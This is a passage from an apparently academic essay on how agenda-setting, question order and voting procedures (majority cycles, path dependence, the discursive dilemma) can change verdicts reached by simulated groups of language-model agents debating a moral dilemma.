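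The Reddit data give a rough upper limit on how often cycles could occur. If two of three agents share a first choice, that choice beats every other option, so a cycle requires three different favourites. Claude and GPT-4.1, answering independently, chose the same verdict on 66.1% of dilemmas, so adding a third model could create a cycle in at most about a third of dilemmas. If the agents' three favourites were the only options and their lower rankings were random, a quarter of those cases would produce cycles, or about 8% of all dilemmas.

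A simulation whose agents hold opposing moral views could go well past that figure. Researchers choose a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, and a Kantian, who judges them by duties, because the two will disagree. A cycle among three agents requires three different favourites, and such disagreement makes that more likely. A single agent can also produce a cycle, since models' pairwise moral choices often fit no consistent ranking.

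Ingham (2013) finds neither good theoretical reason nor solid evidence that deliberation among people removes cycles by helping them agree on what they disagree about. He is responding to a dispute started by the political scientist William Riker, who thought that cycles undermined the idea of a popular will. Ingham thinks cycles are a much bigger problem for some theories of democracy than for others.

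### Reaching a verdict nobody wants

When options can vary continuously, an agenda can produce verdicts other than the agents' favourites. Suppose the agents score the girlfriend's blame and the man's blame from 0 to 10 instead of picking from a list. Agent 1's ideal verdict is 7 for her and 3 for him, agent 2's is 3 and 3, and agent 3's is 7 and 7. Each agent prefers whichever proposal is closer to its ideal. The moderator starts from 6 and 4 and puts four new proposals to a vote, one at a time.

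| Proposal (her blame, his blame) | Distance from agent 1's ideal | Distance from agent 2's ideal | Distance from agent 3's ideal | Who votes for it over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | starting point |
| 5, 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | agents 2 and 3 |
| 8, 5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.2 | agents 1 and 3 |
| 8, 2 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | agents 1 and 2 |
| 2, 7 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 | agents 2 and 3 |

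The group began by putting most of the blame on her and ended by putting most of it on him. A majority backed every step, yet all three agents prefer the first proposal to the last and would vote for it if the moderator put the two side by side.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this can always happen when no proposal is safe from defeat. For any two points in the space, a finite chain of majority votes then leads from one to the other. The result depends on several conditions:

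- The options fill a space of two or more dimensions, and voters prefer points closer to their ideal.
- No point in the space can survive a vote against every other point. With three voters, this is so unless their ideals lie on a single line.
- Voters vote sincerely at each step, and their ideals don't change.
- The agenda-setter knows those ideals, may propose any point, and decides when to stop.

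*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxes the assumption about distance, requiring only that voters have continuous preferences and that no two voters have the same preferences locally. A sequence of majority votes can still reach virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

In practice the setter has less freedom than the theorem suggests. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller study the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half the voters on or to each side. For three voters it is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideals. A proposal at distance d from the centre of a yolk with radius r can lose only to proposals within d + 2r of that centre. The yolk in the example has a radius of about 1.2, so each vote can move the group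 at most about 2.4 points further from the centre. Feld and colleagues conclude that moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

A simulation with five fixed verdicts does not allow this kind of drift. A simulation comes closer to McKelvey's conditions if the moderator keeps redrafting a joint statement and asks for approval of each draft.

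### Path independence and Arrow's theorem

The economist Charles Plott gave a general definition of what these agendas lack. Plott (1973) studied choice functions, which take any set of options and return the chosen ones. A choice function C is path independent when, for any two sets of options S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

Here S ∪ T contains everything in either set. A group that chooses from all the options at once must get the same result as one that splits them into two sets, chooses from each, and then chooses between the winners. With the majority cycle, choosing from {A, B} first and then comparing the winner with C gives C, while choosing from {B, C} first and then comparing the winner with A gives A, so no choice from all three options could match both results.

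Path independence is closely linked to the best-known result in social choice, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. He showed that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it must follow unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person. The second condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Vannucci notes that Arrow defended it as a guard against manipulation of the agenda's content.

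Arrow also required the group's preferences to form a ranking, and he defended this partly by arguing that the outcome would then not depend on the path to it. Plott showed that a ranking guarantees path independence, but that a rule that may return several options can be path independent without one. For example, a rule could keep every verdict unless everyone prefers the same alternative to it. In the Disneyland case it would keep all three verdicts, so the order would not affect the result, but the rule would not narrow the choice.

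If the rule must always return exactly one verdict, path independence forces the choices to fit a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies again. A researcher who wants one verdict from every possible group of agents, regardless of the agenda, has to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

The usual choice is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives by collecting complete rankings at once. Under the Borda count, each agent gives two points to its favourite of three options, one to the next and none to the last. There is no sequence of votes, but in the majority cycle each verdict gets three points, so the rule needs a way to break ties. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed priority list of the options to break ties in its test of five voting rules. For a group in a cycle, the order of that list would determine the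 Borda result.

### A flying club and committees in the laboratory

Agendas can also determine the winner when people vote. Plott and the law professor Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and make-up of its fleet. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, with strong disagreement over those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted.

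Members can't vote on several hundred fleets in pairs at one meeting, so an agenda has to remove many at a time, for instance by fixing the number of aircraft before their type. Members then vote on bundles of options, and it becomes unclear what counts as a sincere vote. In the Disneyland case, a moderator could first ask whether anyone was at fault, which puts B against the bundle of A and C. Agent 1 could vote for the bundle because it contains the agent's favourite option, or against it because it contains the agent's least favourite.

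One meeting can't show that the agenda caused the result, since the members might have chosen that fleet anyway. Levine and Plott (1975) therefore reported several series of laboratory experiments alongside the club's decision. Plott judged that the experiments left little doubt that the agenda can strongly influence a committee's choice. He cautioned in a follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), that the result clearly held where committee members could barely talk to one another, but that researchers had yet to establish how far beyond that it extended.

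In later experiments, the chair set the order of a series of yes-or-no proposals. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that chairs used the order to their own advantage and that the other members did little to punish them. Members also traded votes, which favoured the early proposals. These trades require members to remember who supported whom, and simulated agents can do this only if earlier votes stay in their input.

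### Who sets the agenda in a simulation

In a simulated deliberation, whoever writes the moderator's script sets the agenda, often without meaning to. The script determines which verdicts are available, whether the group compares them in pairs, when discussion ends, and what happens if the agents don't agree.

In some systems, a model makes part of this choice during the discussion. *Consilience* (2026) gives a controller model the transcript and the agents' current beliefs and has it choose among five actions. Four prompt further discussion, and the fifth ends it and collects every agent's final vote. A controller that calls the vote whenever its preferred option is ahead would have a good deal of influence without contributing any arguments.

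A default can matter just as much. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a system that adopts the first agent's solution if agents using a voting protocol reach no decision within the round limit. If the three Disneyland agents kept voting for their favourites, each verdict would get one vote in every round, and the group would adopt agent 1's verdict that the girlfriend was at fault.

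The closest experiment with language models tests control over a single proposal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives, each trying to get the most points for its own group. One representative chose the only plan put to a vote. With GPT-4.1 in all three roles, Ali ran 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each made at least one group lose points. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group.

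In a second set of games, Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity. One game had these payoffs, and P3 was the result if the vote failed.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| P2 | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second representative asked for P1, which would have left everyone better off. The proposer put P2 to a vote instead, the second representative vetoed it, and all three got the fallback. P4 would have been better for the proposer than P1 and still benefited the others, but the proposer did not put it to a vote either.

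This was typical. Across 60 such games, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone only six times, although two of the four plans did so and a random choice would have picked one of them half the time. When Ali added a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Over both versions, the voters passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

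The agents voted in their own interests, but these votes don't show whether they would vote sincerely or strategically in a sequence. When a single offer faces a fixed fallback, there is no later vote to plan for, so both kinds of voter behave identically. Ali also gave each voter an explicit comparison of its own payoffs. The proposers' failures are more informative, because choosing an offer that will pass and voting strategically both require predicting other agents' votes. If other models predict votes as poorly as Qwen did without the counts, sincere voting is the safer assumption for them. The improvement with the counts doesn't prove that the proposer learned to look ahead, because it can do well by picking the plan with the highest count.

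Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have built a test of strategic voting in which a model is given the other ballots and the software checks whether any false ballot would have given it a better result. They report no results from language models yet, and all five of their voting rules collect the ballots at once. The earlier paper *LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, found that the voting method and the order of presentation influenced outcomes when GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted, but that order effect concerns how options are listed, not the sequence of votes. No published experiment appears to have run the same group of agents through different sequences of votes on the same moral options, so applying the committee findings to simulated deliberations is an inference.

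The mathematics applies to any voters with fixed rankings, whether people or models. But agents' rankings may change when the transcript shows how the group has just voted. In the agenda "A against B, winner against C", C wins the second vote only if agents 2 and 3 both support it. Agent 3 has just voted for A, so inertia would pull it towards A again, and conformity would pull agent 2 towards A because the majority chose it. If each independently had a 30% chance of switching to A, C would win 49% of the time instead of always. The late option's advantage would then be much smaller than the theory predicts, and with stronger conformity the winner of the first vote would usually win the second too.

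## The order of sub-questions: how it can reverse a moral answer

A moderator can break a dilemma into smaller questions and derive a verdict from the answers, rather than have the group vote on rival verdicts. The Disneyland case divides easily into three questions: Did the girlfriend break a duty when she made the trip a condition of staying together? Does that duty outweigh whatever good the trip would do her? Was what she did wrong? The order in which the group takes up these questions can determine whether it condemns her.

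The order of sub-questions can reverse a moral answer in two ways. First, earlier answers can logically bind later ones. For example, a group that has found that a person broke a duty, and that the duty outweighs the benefit of her act, can't consistently find that she did nothing wrong. This can reverse a verdict even if no agent changes its mind. Second, earlier answers can influence later ones without settling them, as when someone who has just condemned one act judges the next more harshly. Logic alone is enough to work out when the first effect will reverse a verdict, but measuring the strength of the second requires experiments.

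### Three agents and three questions

Let p stand for "the act broke a duty", q for "the duty outweighs the benefit" and r for "the act was wrong". Suppose everyone accepts that r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| | p: broke a duty | q: duty outweighs benefit | r: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

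Agent 2 thinks the girlfriend had a duty to be more patient with her partner, but only a light one. Agent 3 thinks people may end a relationship for any reason, but that a real duty would have counted for more than a holiday. Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for condemning her while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, traces interest in it to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's work on courts. In the kind of case they studied, a plaintiff should win only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but thinks the conduct would have breached one, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges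 accept each condition, but two would rule for the defendant.

Now suppose the three agents vote on one question at a time and earlier decisions stand. If those decisions already settle the next question, the group accepts the answer they imply, even if the majority disagrees.

| Order of questions | Decided by majority | Forced by logic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | p yes, q yes | r yes | wrong |
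| q, p, r | q yes, p yes | r yes | wrong |
| p, r, q | p yes, r no | q no | not wrong |
| r, p, q | r no, p yes | q no | not wrong |
| q, r, p | q yes, r no | p no | not wrong |
| r, q, p | r no, q yes | p no | not wrong |

The group finds the act wrong in the two orders that put r last and not wrong in the other four, although nobody changes an answer. The order swing, the gap between the highest and lowest probability of a verdict across the orders, is therefore 100 percentage points.

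In every row, the group's answer to the last question goes against the majority. In a vote between rival options, by contrast, the option that enters last has the advantage if agents vote sincerely. The group's final answers are exactly agent 1's when r comes last, agent 2's when q does and agent 3's when p does, so the moderator can choose whose view the group adopts by choosing the last question.

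If each of three agents were equally likely to accept or reject p and q, independently, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of their views would produce the dilemma, or 9.4%. The dilemma can be more common in larger groups. If 60% of a large group accept p and 60% accept q, with no connection between the two, only 36% accept both, so majorities almost always accept each reason and reject the conclusion.

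Settling the reasons first can turn "not wrong" into "wrong" but never the reverse, because anyone who accepts r must accept p and q, so a majority for r guarantees majorities for both reasons. The direction reverses if either reason is enough by itself. Suppose an act is wrong if it breaks a promise or if it does more harm than good. One agent accepts only the first charge, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Each charge fails by two votes to one, so settling the reasons first clears the act, though two of the three agents think it wrong. A moderator who decides whether both reasons are required or either is enough therefore also decides which way the order can change the group's answer.

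### List's condition for avoiding path dependence

Christian List gives the general condition in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004. List starts with an agent's dispositions, the answers it would give to each question in isolation. The agent, which may be a person or a group, then takes the questions in some order. It follows its disposition on each question unless its earlier answers already imply an answer, which it then accepts. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule.

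The rule guarantees that the final answers are consistent with one another, but not that they would be the same in another order. List proves that some pair of orders will lead to opposite answers on a question if and only if the agent's dispositions cannot all be true together. In the example above, the majority's dispositions are p, q and not-r. Any two of these are compatible but all three are not, so the rule overrides the disposition on whichever question comes last.

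A single mind can have this problem. In List's example, someone is inclined to accept each of these five statements when considering it alone:

- Young people are to be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they are, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If it does, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

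If he starts with the two statements about freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable, and later has to deny that cutting crime would justify it. If he starts with the two about crime, he concludes that service is justifiable, and ends by denying that young people should be free to plan their own lives. His reasoning is valid both times. A consistent person could avoid the problem by noticing that the five statements conflict. But when language models choose between pairs of moral options, their choices often don't fit any ranking, so their dispositions may well contain such conflicts.

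Gaps in an agent's views can cause a milder dependence on order. Suppose the agent accepts p and q, which together imply r, but has no settled answer on r. If r comes last, the agent infers it from p and q, but if r comes first, the agent leaves it open and never returns to it. List calls this weak path dependence, because the two results differ without contradicting each other.

For a group, consistent members aren't enough. List proves that no method of voting on each question separately can satisfy all of the following:

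- It accepts any combination of consistent individual views.
- It counts every member equally.
- It always gives a definite answer to every question.
- The result never depends on the order.

The theorem implies that some possible group will be sensitive to order, not that every group is. Here "voting on each question separately" means that the same rule determines the group's answer to every statement from the members' answers to it, and that the rule treats a statement and its denial alike.

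List's example of a group, adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, shows how large the effect can be. Three ministers vote on whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. All agree that the government can afford two of the spending increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

| | Education | Health care | Defence | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
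| Minister 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | yes | no |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise, approves education and health care, and must then turn down defence. If it votes on the three spending items first, it approves all of them and must then raise taxes, even though every minister opposes this. The same could happen with a moral verdict. If an act is wrong only when it meets three conditions, and each of three agents thinks a different one is missing, all three think the act is permissible. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the group judges the act wrong.

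### Ways out, and what they cost

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of List's requirements, for example by demanding more than a simple majority. With three questions, such as p, q and r, the group's answers can never conflict if it accepts a statement only when more than two thirds of its members do. No consistent member can accept all three of p, q and not-r, so each accepts at most two, and average support for the three can't exceed two thirds. With m distinct questions, the threshold is (m − 1)/m.

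The drawback is that among three agents, "more than two thirds" means all of them, so the group in the example would reach no answer on any question. The milder kind of path dependence also remains. Suppose four of ten agents accept both p and q, three accept only p and three accept only q. Seven accept each reason, which clears the threshold, but only six reject r, which doesn't. If r comes last, the group concludes from its reasons that the act is wrong, even though only four agents think so. If r comes first, the group leaves open whether the act is wrong.

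Another option, which List calls dictatorship, is to let one member decide every sub-question. The order then can't change the answer if that member is consistent, but having one member decide defeats the purpose of assembling several agents.

The third option depends on who is in the group. Suppose we can arrange the members in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List calls this unidimensional alignment. A majority vote among an odd number of members then gives the same answers as the member in the middle, and since that member is consistent, so is the group. Our three agents can't be arranged this way, because p, q and r would each need a different agent at the end of the line. If agent 3 rejected q as well as p, the line could run 1, 2, 3. The group would then adopt agent 2's answers and find the act not wrong, whichever of the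 six orders it took the questions in.

List suggests that people might reach such an arrangement by agreeing on what they disagree about, for instance on a scale from liberal to conservative. In a simulated deliberation, this would depend on which moral views the participants are given. Participants with strict, moderate and lenient versions of one view may well fit such an arrangement, but a consequentialist, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist, who judges acts by the character they express, have less reason to.

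Fixing the order doesn't solve the problem either, because path dependence gives members a reason to misreport their views. In the sequence that starts with taxes, minister 3 can vote against health care, which she supports, so that the government still has room for defence. List proves that no single member can gain by misreporting her views if every order would give the same result and more support never hurts a statement's chances.

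### Changing the questions instead of their order

A moderator can also leave the order alone and change which questions the group considers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) opens with the example of a central bank's chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. He replaces that question with two others.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
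|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The board accepts that the economy will grow and that growth brings inflation, so it is committed to inflation without having voted on it. The chair didn't need to control the order of the questions to get this result. A moderator can also reach a verdict in the Disneyland case without a vote on it, by asking only whether the girlfriend broke a duty and whether that duty outweighs the benefit, and then recording the conclusion that follows.

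Rephrasing the questions can have the same effect even when the old and new agendas settle the same set of statements. Dietrich calls such agendas equivalent, since they pose essentially the same problem in different words. For example, the forum's four verdicts ("girlfriend at fault", "man at fault", "both" and "neither") contain the same information as two yes-or-no questions, whether she is at fault and whether he is.

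Of the three agents whose preferences ran in a circle in the votes between options, agent 1 most wanted to find the girlfriend alone at fault, agent 2 neither person and agent 3 both. If the group votes separately on her conduct and his, two of the three agents find her at fault and two clear him. The result is agent 1's favourite, "girlfriend at fault", even though agents 2 and 3 both prefer "both at fault". Reversing the order of the two questions wouldn't change this, so control over the outcome passes from whoever sets the order to whoever splits the verdict into questions.

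Dietrich defines three kinds of protection against such changes. A method of group judgment has basic protection if the agenda-setter cannot change its answer to a question by adding or dropping other questions. It has full protection if the same holds for every answer that its decisions imply. It has focal protection if the agenda-setter cannot reverse a conclusion that all members share, including one that the group never votes on.

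A simple rule can have basic protection but lack focal protection. Suppose the group answers yes to p, q or r only when every agent says yes, and otherwise answers no. In the three-agent example it answers no to all three. These answers are consistent, and neither the order nor the choice of questions can change them, so the rule has basic protection. But every agent believes that at least one of p and q is true, and the group has denied both, so the rule lacks focal protection. The rule also favours whichever answer counts as "no", so a moderator who reworded p as "the act respected every duty" would change the result.

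Dietrich proves that this kind of trade-off is nearly unavoidable. If an agenda has at least three distinct questions, only a dictatorship can offer basic and focal protection together while adopting any set of answers that all members share. The exception is a nested agenda, in which the questions form a single scale, such as "was her share of the blame at least 10%?", "at least 20%?", and so on. For almost any agenda with more than one question, only dictatorships and rules that ignore the members' views offer full protection.

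A group that can't prevent every kind of manipulation can still choose which kind to worry about. When a researcher writes the questions in advance and uses the same ones for every dilemma, reversals caused by a hostile chair are a smaller concern than reversals caused by an innocent choice of wording. The researcher may never learn that a different wording would have changed the verdict.

### Settling the reasons or voting on the verdict

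A group can avoid choosing among the six orders by voting only on the reasons and deriving the verdict from them (a premise-based procedure) or by voting only on the verdict (a conclusion-based procedure). In the Disneyland example, the girlfriend is in the wrong under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure corresponds to asking for r last, and the conclusion-based procedure corresponds to asking for r first and stopping there.

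The main argument for the premise-based procedure is that it lets the group give reasons for its verdict. A court has to justify its rulings, and a group that wants to treat the next case consistently needs reasons it can apply again. If our three agents clear the girlfriend by voting on r, they can't give a majority opinion saying why. Two of them thought she broke a duty and two thought such a duty would outweigh the benefit, so the majority findings would contradict the verdict.

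The procedure can also be more accurate when the questions have correct answers. Suppose p and q are each equally likely to be true or false, and every agent judges each correctly 70% of the time, independently. The table shows how often each procedure reaches the correct verdict on r.

| Agents | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 11 | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% |

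An agent recognises a wrong act only if it is right about both reasons, p and q, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A very large group voting on the verdict would therefore miss every wrong act, while separate votes on p and q would both come out right. This advantage requires a large group. With three agents, the usual number in a simulated deliberation, the two procedures are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. The premise-based procedure recognises a wrong act 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the verdict, and condemns an innocent one 13% of the time, compared with 8%.

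The conclusion-based procedure needs much less agreement, because it works even if the agents disagree about which reasons matter, as they often will in moral cases. Everyone on a court accepts that a breach of contract requires a contract, but a consequentialist agent has no reason to accept that an act is wrong only if it breaks a duty, so the rule connecting p, q and r is in dispute. List's model allows members to disagree about such rules and vote on them, but each additional vote adds another way for the majority's answers to conflict.

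Conclusion-based voting is also less open to manipulation than premise-based voting, according to *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007). Under the premise-based procedure, agent 2 can prevent a finding of wrongdoing by denying that the girlfriend broke a duty, although it believes she did. Agents who care about getting the reasons right have no reason to do this. But Dietrich and List show that if agents care only about the outcome, the two procedures lead to identical judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by voting differently. In our example, agents 2 and 3 would both vote against any reason that could lead to r, so the premise-based procedure would clear the girlfriend too.

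This makes the instructions important for language models, because an agent prompted to win the argument has an outcome to protect, unlike one prompted to answer each question truthfully. Researchers who record only the votes can't tell whether an agent rejected a reason because of the evidence or because of the conclusion it supported.

Both procedures assume that the group never reconsiders, but people often do. Someone who accepts two plausible premises and then sees that they condemn a harmless act may decide that one of the premises was wrong. List mentions a priority-to-the-present rule, under which the group keeps its newest answer and revises older ones to fit. If our agents used this rule and took r last, they would clear the girlfriend and go back to drop p or q. Without revision, the same order of questions would give the opposite verdict. Whether a moderator lets the group reopen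 earlier questions can therefore matter as much as the order.

### Questions that should not affect each other

The order of questions should matter only when the questions are related. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, turn this idea into a test. Suppose an agenda divides into two parts, and any consistent set of answers to one part is compatible with any consistent set of answers to the other. A method is agenda separable if deciding each part alone and combining the results gives the same outcome as deciding everything together. In their example, people label photographs. Whether one picture shows Paris is unrelated to whether another shows Rome, so votes on the first picture shouldn't affect the label for the second.

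Whether the girlfriend was at fault and whether the man was are separate questions in this sense, since all four combinations of answers are possible. A method that lacks separability can still make the answer to one depend on the other. One such method counts the questions on which each agent disagrees with the group's answers, then picks the answers that make the highest count as low as possible. Suppose one of two agents thinks both partners were at fault and the other thinks neither was. If the questions are decided together, the method chooses "only she was" or "only he was", because each agent disagrees with these on one question, while "both" and "neither" each leave one agent disagreeing on two. The group ends up with a verdict that both agents reject. If the questions are decided separately, each is a tie.

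Most of the methods that Lang and colleagues examine pass the test. One of them, the median rule, considers all the questions at once and chooses the consistent set of answers that agrees with the agents' individual answers most often, so it needs no sequence. In the dilemma about p, q and r, however, it produces a three-way tie. Each agent's set of answers matches five of the nine individual answers, and rejecting all three statements matches four. Answering the questions in sequence had hidden this tie. To get a single verdict, the researcher must add a way to break the tie, such as a priority list, which then determines the verdict as the order of questions did before.

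The ranked agenda rule settles the answers with the most support first, so the moderator does not choose the sequence. With List's three ministers, the unanimous rejection of a tax rise would be fixed before any spending item, so the government could not adopt the rise that all its members opposed. A tie-break would still be needed to decide which spending item to drop, since all three have the same two-to-one support.

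Separability also gives limited protection against tactical answers, because an agent can't change the result on one part of the agenda by misreporting its views on another. But it applies only to combining the agents' answers into the group's answer. If the agents discuss the girlfriend first and the transcript stays in their input, what they wrote about her may change their answers about the man before those answers are combined.

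### Case order in people, including philosophers

Psychologists have studied this kind of influence by showing people moral cases in different orders, many of them versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think diverting the trolley is acceptable and pushing the man isn't.

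In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that in some series of dilemmas like these, people's approval of an act depended on when it appeared. In 2012, Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel reported that order changed people's judgements of acts that most people accept, but had little effect on their judgements of acts that most people reject. Considering the footbridge first makes people more doubtful about diverting the trolley, but they still refuse to push even if they have just approved of diverting it.

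Wiegmann and colleagues found that the order effect ran mostly one way, whereas logical binding alone would predict an effect in both directions. Someone may be inclined to accept that diverting is permissible, that pushing is wrong, and that the two acts are morally alike. If they hold to their first answer and to the likeness, they should condemn diverting when the footbridge comes first and accept pushing when the side track comes first. The asymmetry may arise because people hold the judgement about pushing more firmly, or because the footbridge makes them think about the likeness sooner.

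The last possibility would connect influence to binding. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies List's model to framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently. Gold and List suggest that the framing may determine the order in which a person considers the relevant statements. If the person's dispositions conflict, that order determines the decision. On this account, a change of wording works like a hidden change of agenda within one person. Supporting the account requires evidence that different presentations bring statements to mind in different orders, which can't be determined from the final answers.

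*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers and two other groups by about the same amount. The cases involved three distinctions that philosophers have discussed at length: whether harm is a means or a side effect, whether someone acts or merely lets something happen, and whether luck changes how much blame a person deserves.

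The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Suppose a philosopher considers the footbridge first and then gives diverting the trolley a similar rating. If she is then asked whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, her two ratings suggest that it makes little difference. If she had considered the side track first, she might have rated the cases further apart and then endorsed the principle that harming someone as a means is worse. The order of two examples would have changed a general moral view, which she could then apply to other cases.

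If a group discusses a few examples before agreeing on its principles, the order of those examples could influence the principles and, through them, every verdict that follows. This weakens one argument for settling the reasons before the verdict, which is that principles may seem more reliable than verdicts on particular cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection would reduce the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). They used the trolley problem and a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between public health programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Order and framing substantially affected philosophers' judgments, as much as they affected those of academics from other fields. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging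 them to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case" didn't reduce the effects.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no smaller order effects among people who already knew the trolley problem, who reported a stable opinion about it before the experiment, or who claimed expertise on these specific issues. Self-reported stability is a weak measure, since people may mistake familiarity for a settled view. Even so, the result leaves little support for the idea that order affects only people who haven't thought about the question. Telling an agent to answer as an expert ethicist may therefore not protect its answers from order effects.

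These experiments tested individuals answering hypothetical cases, not groups reaching verdicts. They show that earlier answers can shift later ones when logic alone does not determine the answer, but they did not measure how much a shift in individual ratings would change a collective decision.

### What this means for groups of language models

Existing experiments on models' moral verdicts test this question only indirectly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, Wasson and colleagues, and Bandaru and colleagues all varied some kind of order, but none split a dilemma into sub-questions and changed their sequence, or had a group of models vote on reasons and derive a verdict from the votes.

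In the closest study, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that a judge's scores almost always shifted with the order of the criteria in the prompt. This could be because a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next, but a criterion's place in the list may matter even before the judge has answered anything. The judges were also rating texts, so the study gives a reason to expect an order effect on moral sub-questions but doesn't show its size or direction.

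The Reddit debates do show why the choice of procedure could matter. They are conclusion-based, meaning that the agents settle on a verdict and write their reasons in free text. Even when Claude and GPT-4.1 moved from disagreement to consensus, the values in their replies overlapped only in part, so agents can agree on who was at fault while appealing to different considerations. A vote on those considerations might have supported another verdict, or none.

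Influence alone could produce much of the effect of binding. Suppose no rule forces the group of three agents who judge p, q and r to be consistent, and they vote on r after reading that the group has accepted both p and q. Agents 2 and 3 each privately think r is false, but each has some chance of following the group's findings. If either does, r gets two votes and the group finds the act wrong. If the group votes on r first, it always finds the act not wrong.

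| Chance that each agent follows the group's findings | Act found wrong, r first | Act found wrong, r last | Order swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| 30% | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| 50% | 0% | 75% | 75 points |
| 100% (the same as binding) | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

These chances are assumed, not measured. GPT-4.1 readily adopted verdicts that another agent had just given on the same question, but that doesn't show how much findings on p and q would influence its answer on r. An agent might resist the group's findings on p and q because it has already written a paragraph against one of them, or it might just as easily follow them because together they look like a finished argument.

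Some systems may impose binding without any agent's involvement. If the researcher's software uses a formula to compute the verdict from the group's answers to the sub-questions, the verdict is premise-based whatever the agents think of it. If the software only copies the answers into the next prompt, the agents remain free to contradict them. Agents' private answers can help distinguish binding from influence. Under binding, agents 2 and 3 would still answer "not wrong" if asked alone, while the group's record lists the act as wrong. If the earlier findings had influenced them, their private answers would also have changed.

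## When order dependence counts against a moral verdict

Suppose the Disneyland group blames the girlfriend when GPT-4.1 speaks first and clears her when Claude does. Most readers would trust either verdict less after learning this. Their reasoning might go as follows:

1. The order of speakers or questions has no bearing on what is right.
2. If a method's verdict changes with something that has no bearing on what is right, the method gives only weak support to that verdict.
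3. Some simulated deliberations change their verdicts when the order changes.
4. Those deliberations therefore give only weak support to their verdicts.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates establish the third step, since the same three models leaned toward different verdicts depending on speaking order. The first two steps are more controversial. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has defended a similar argument about people, holding that moral intuitions change with the order and wording of cases, which makes them unreliable in those circumstances, so they need support from other beliefs. His critics' replies also apply to simulations.

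### Learning from what came earlier

Whether the girlfriend wronged her partner doesn't depend on which model answers first. Order can matter morally when people rely on earlier decisions. For example, a court that has ruled one way owes the next litigant similar treatment. A simulated group's verdicts create no such obligation unless someone publishes or acts on them.

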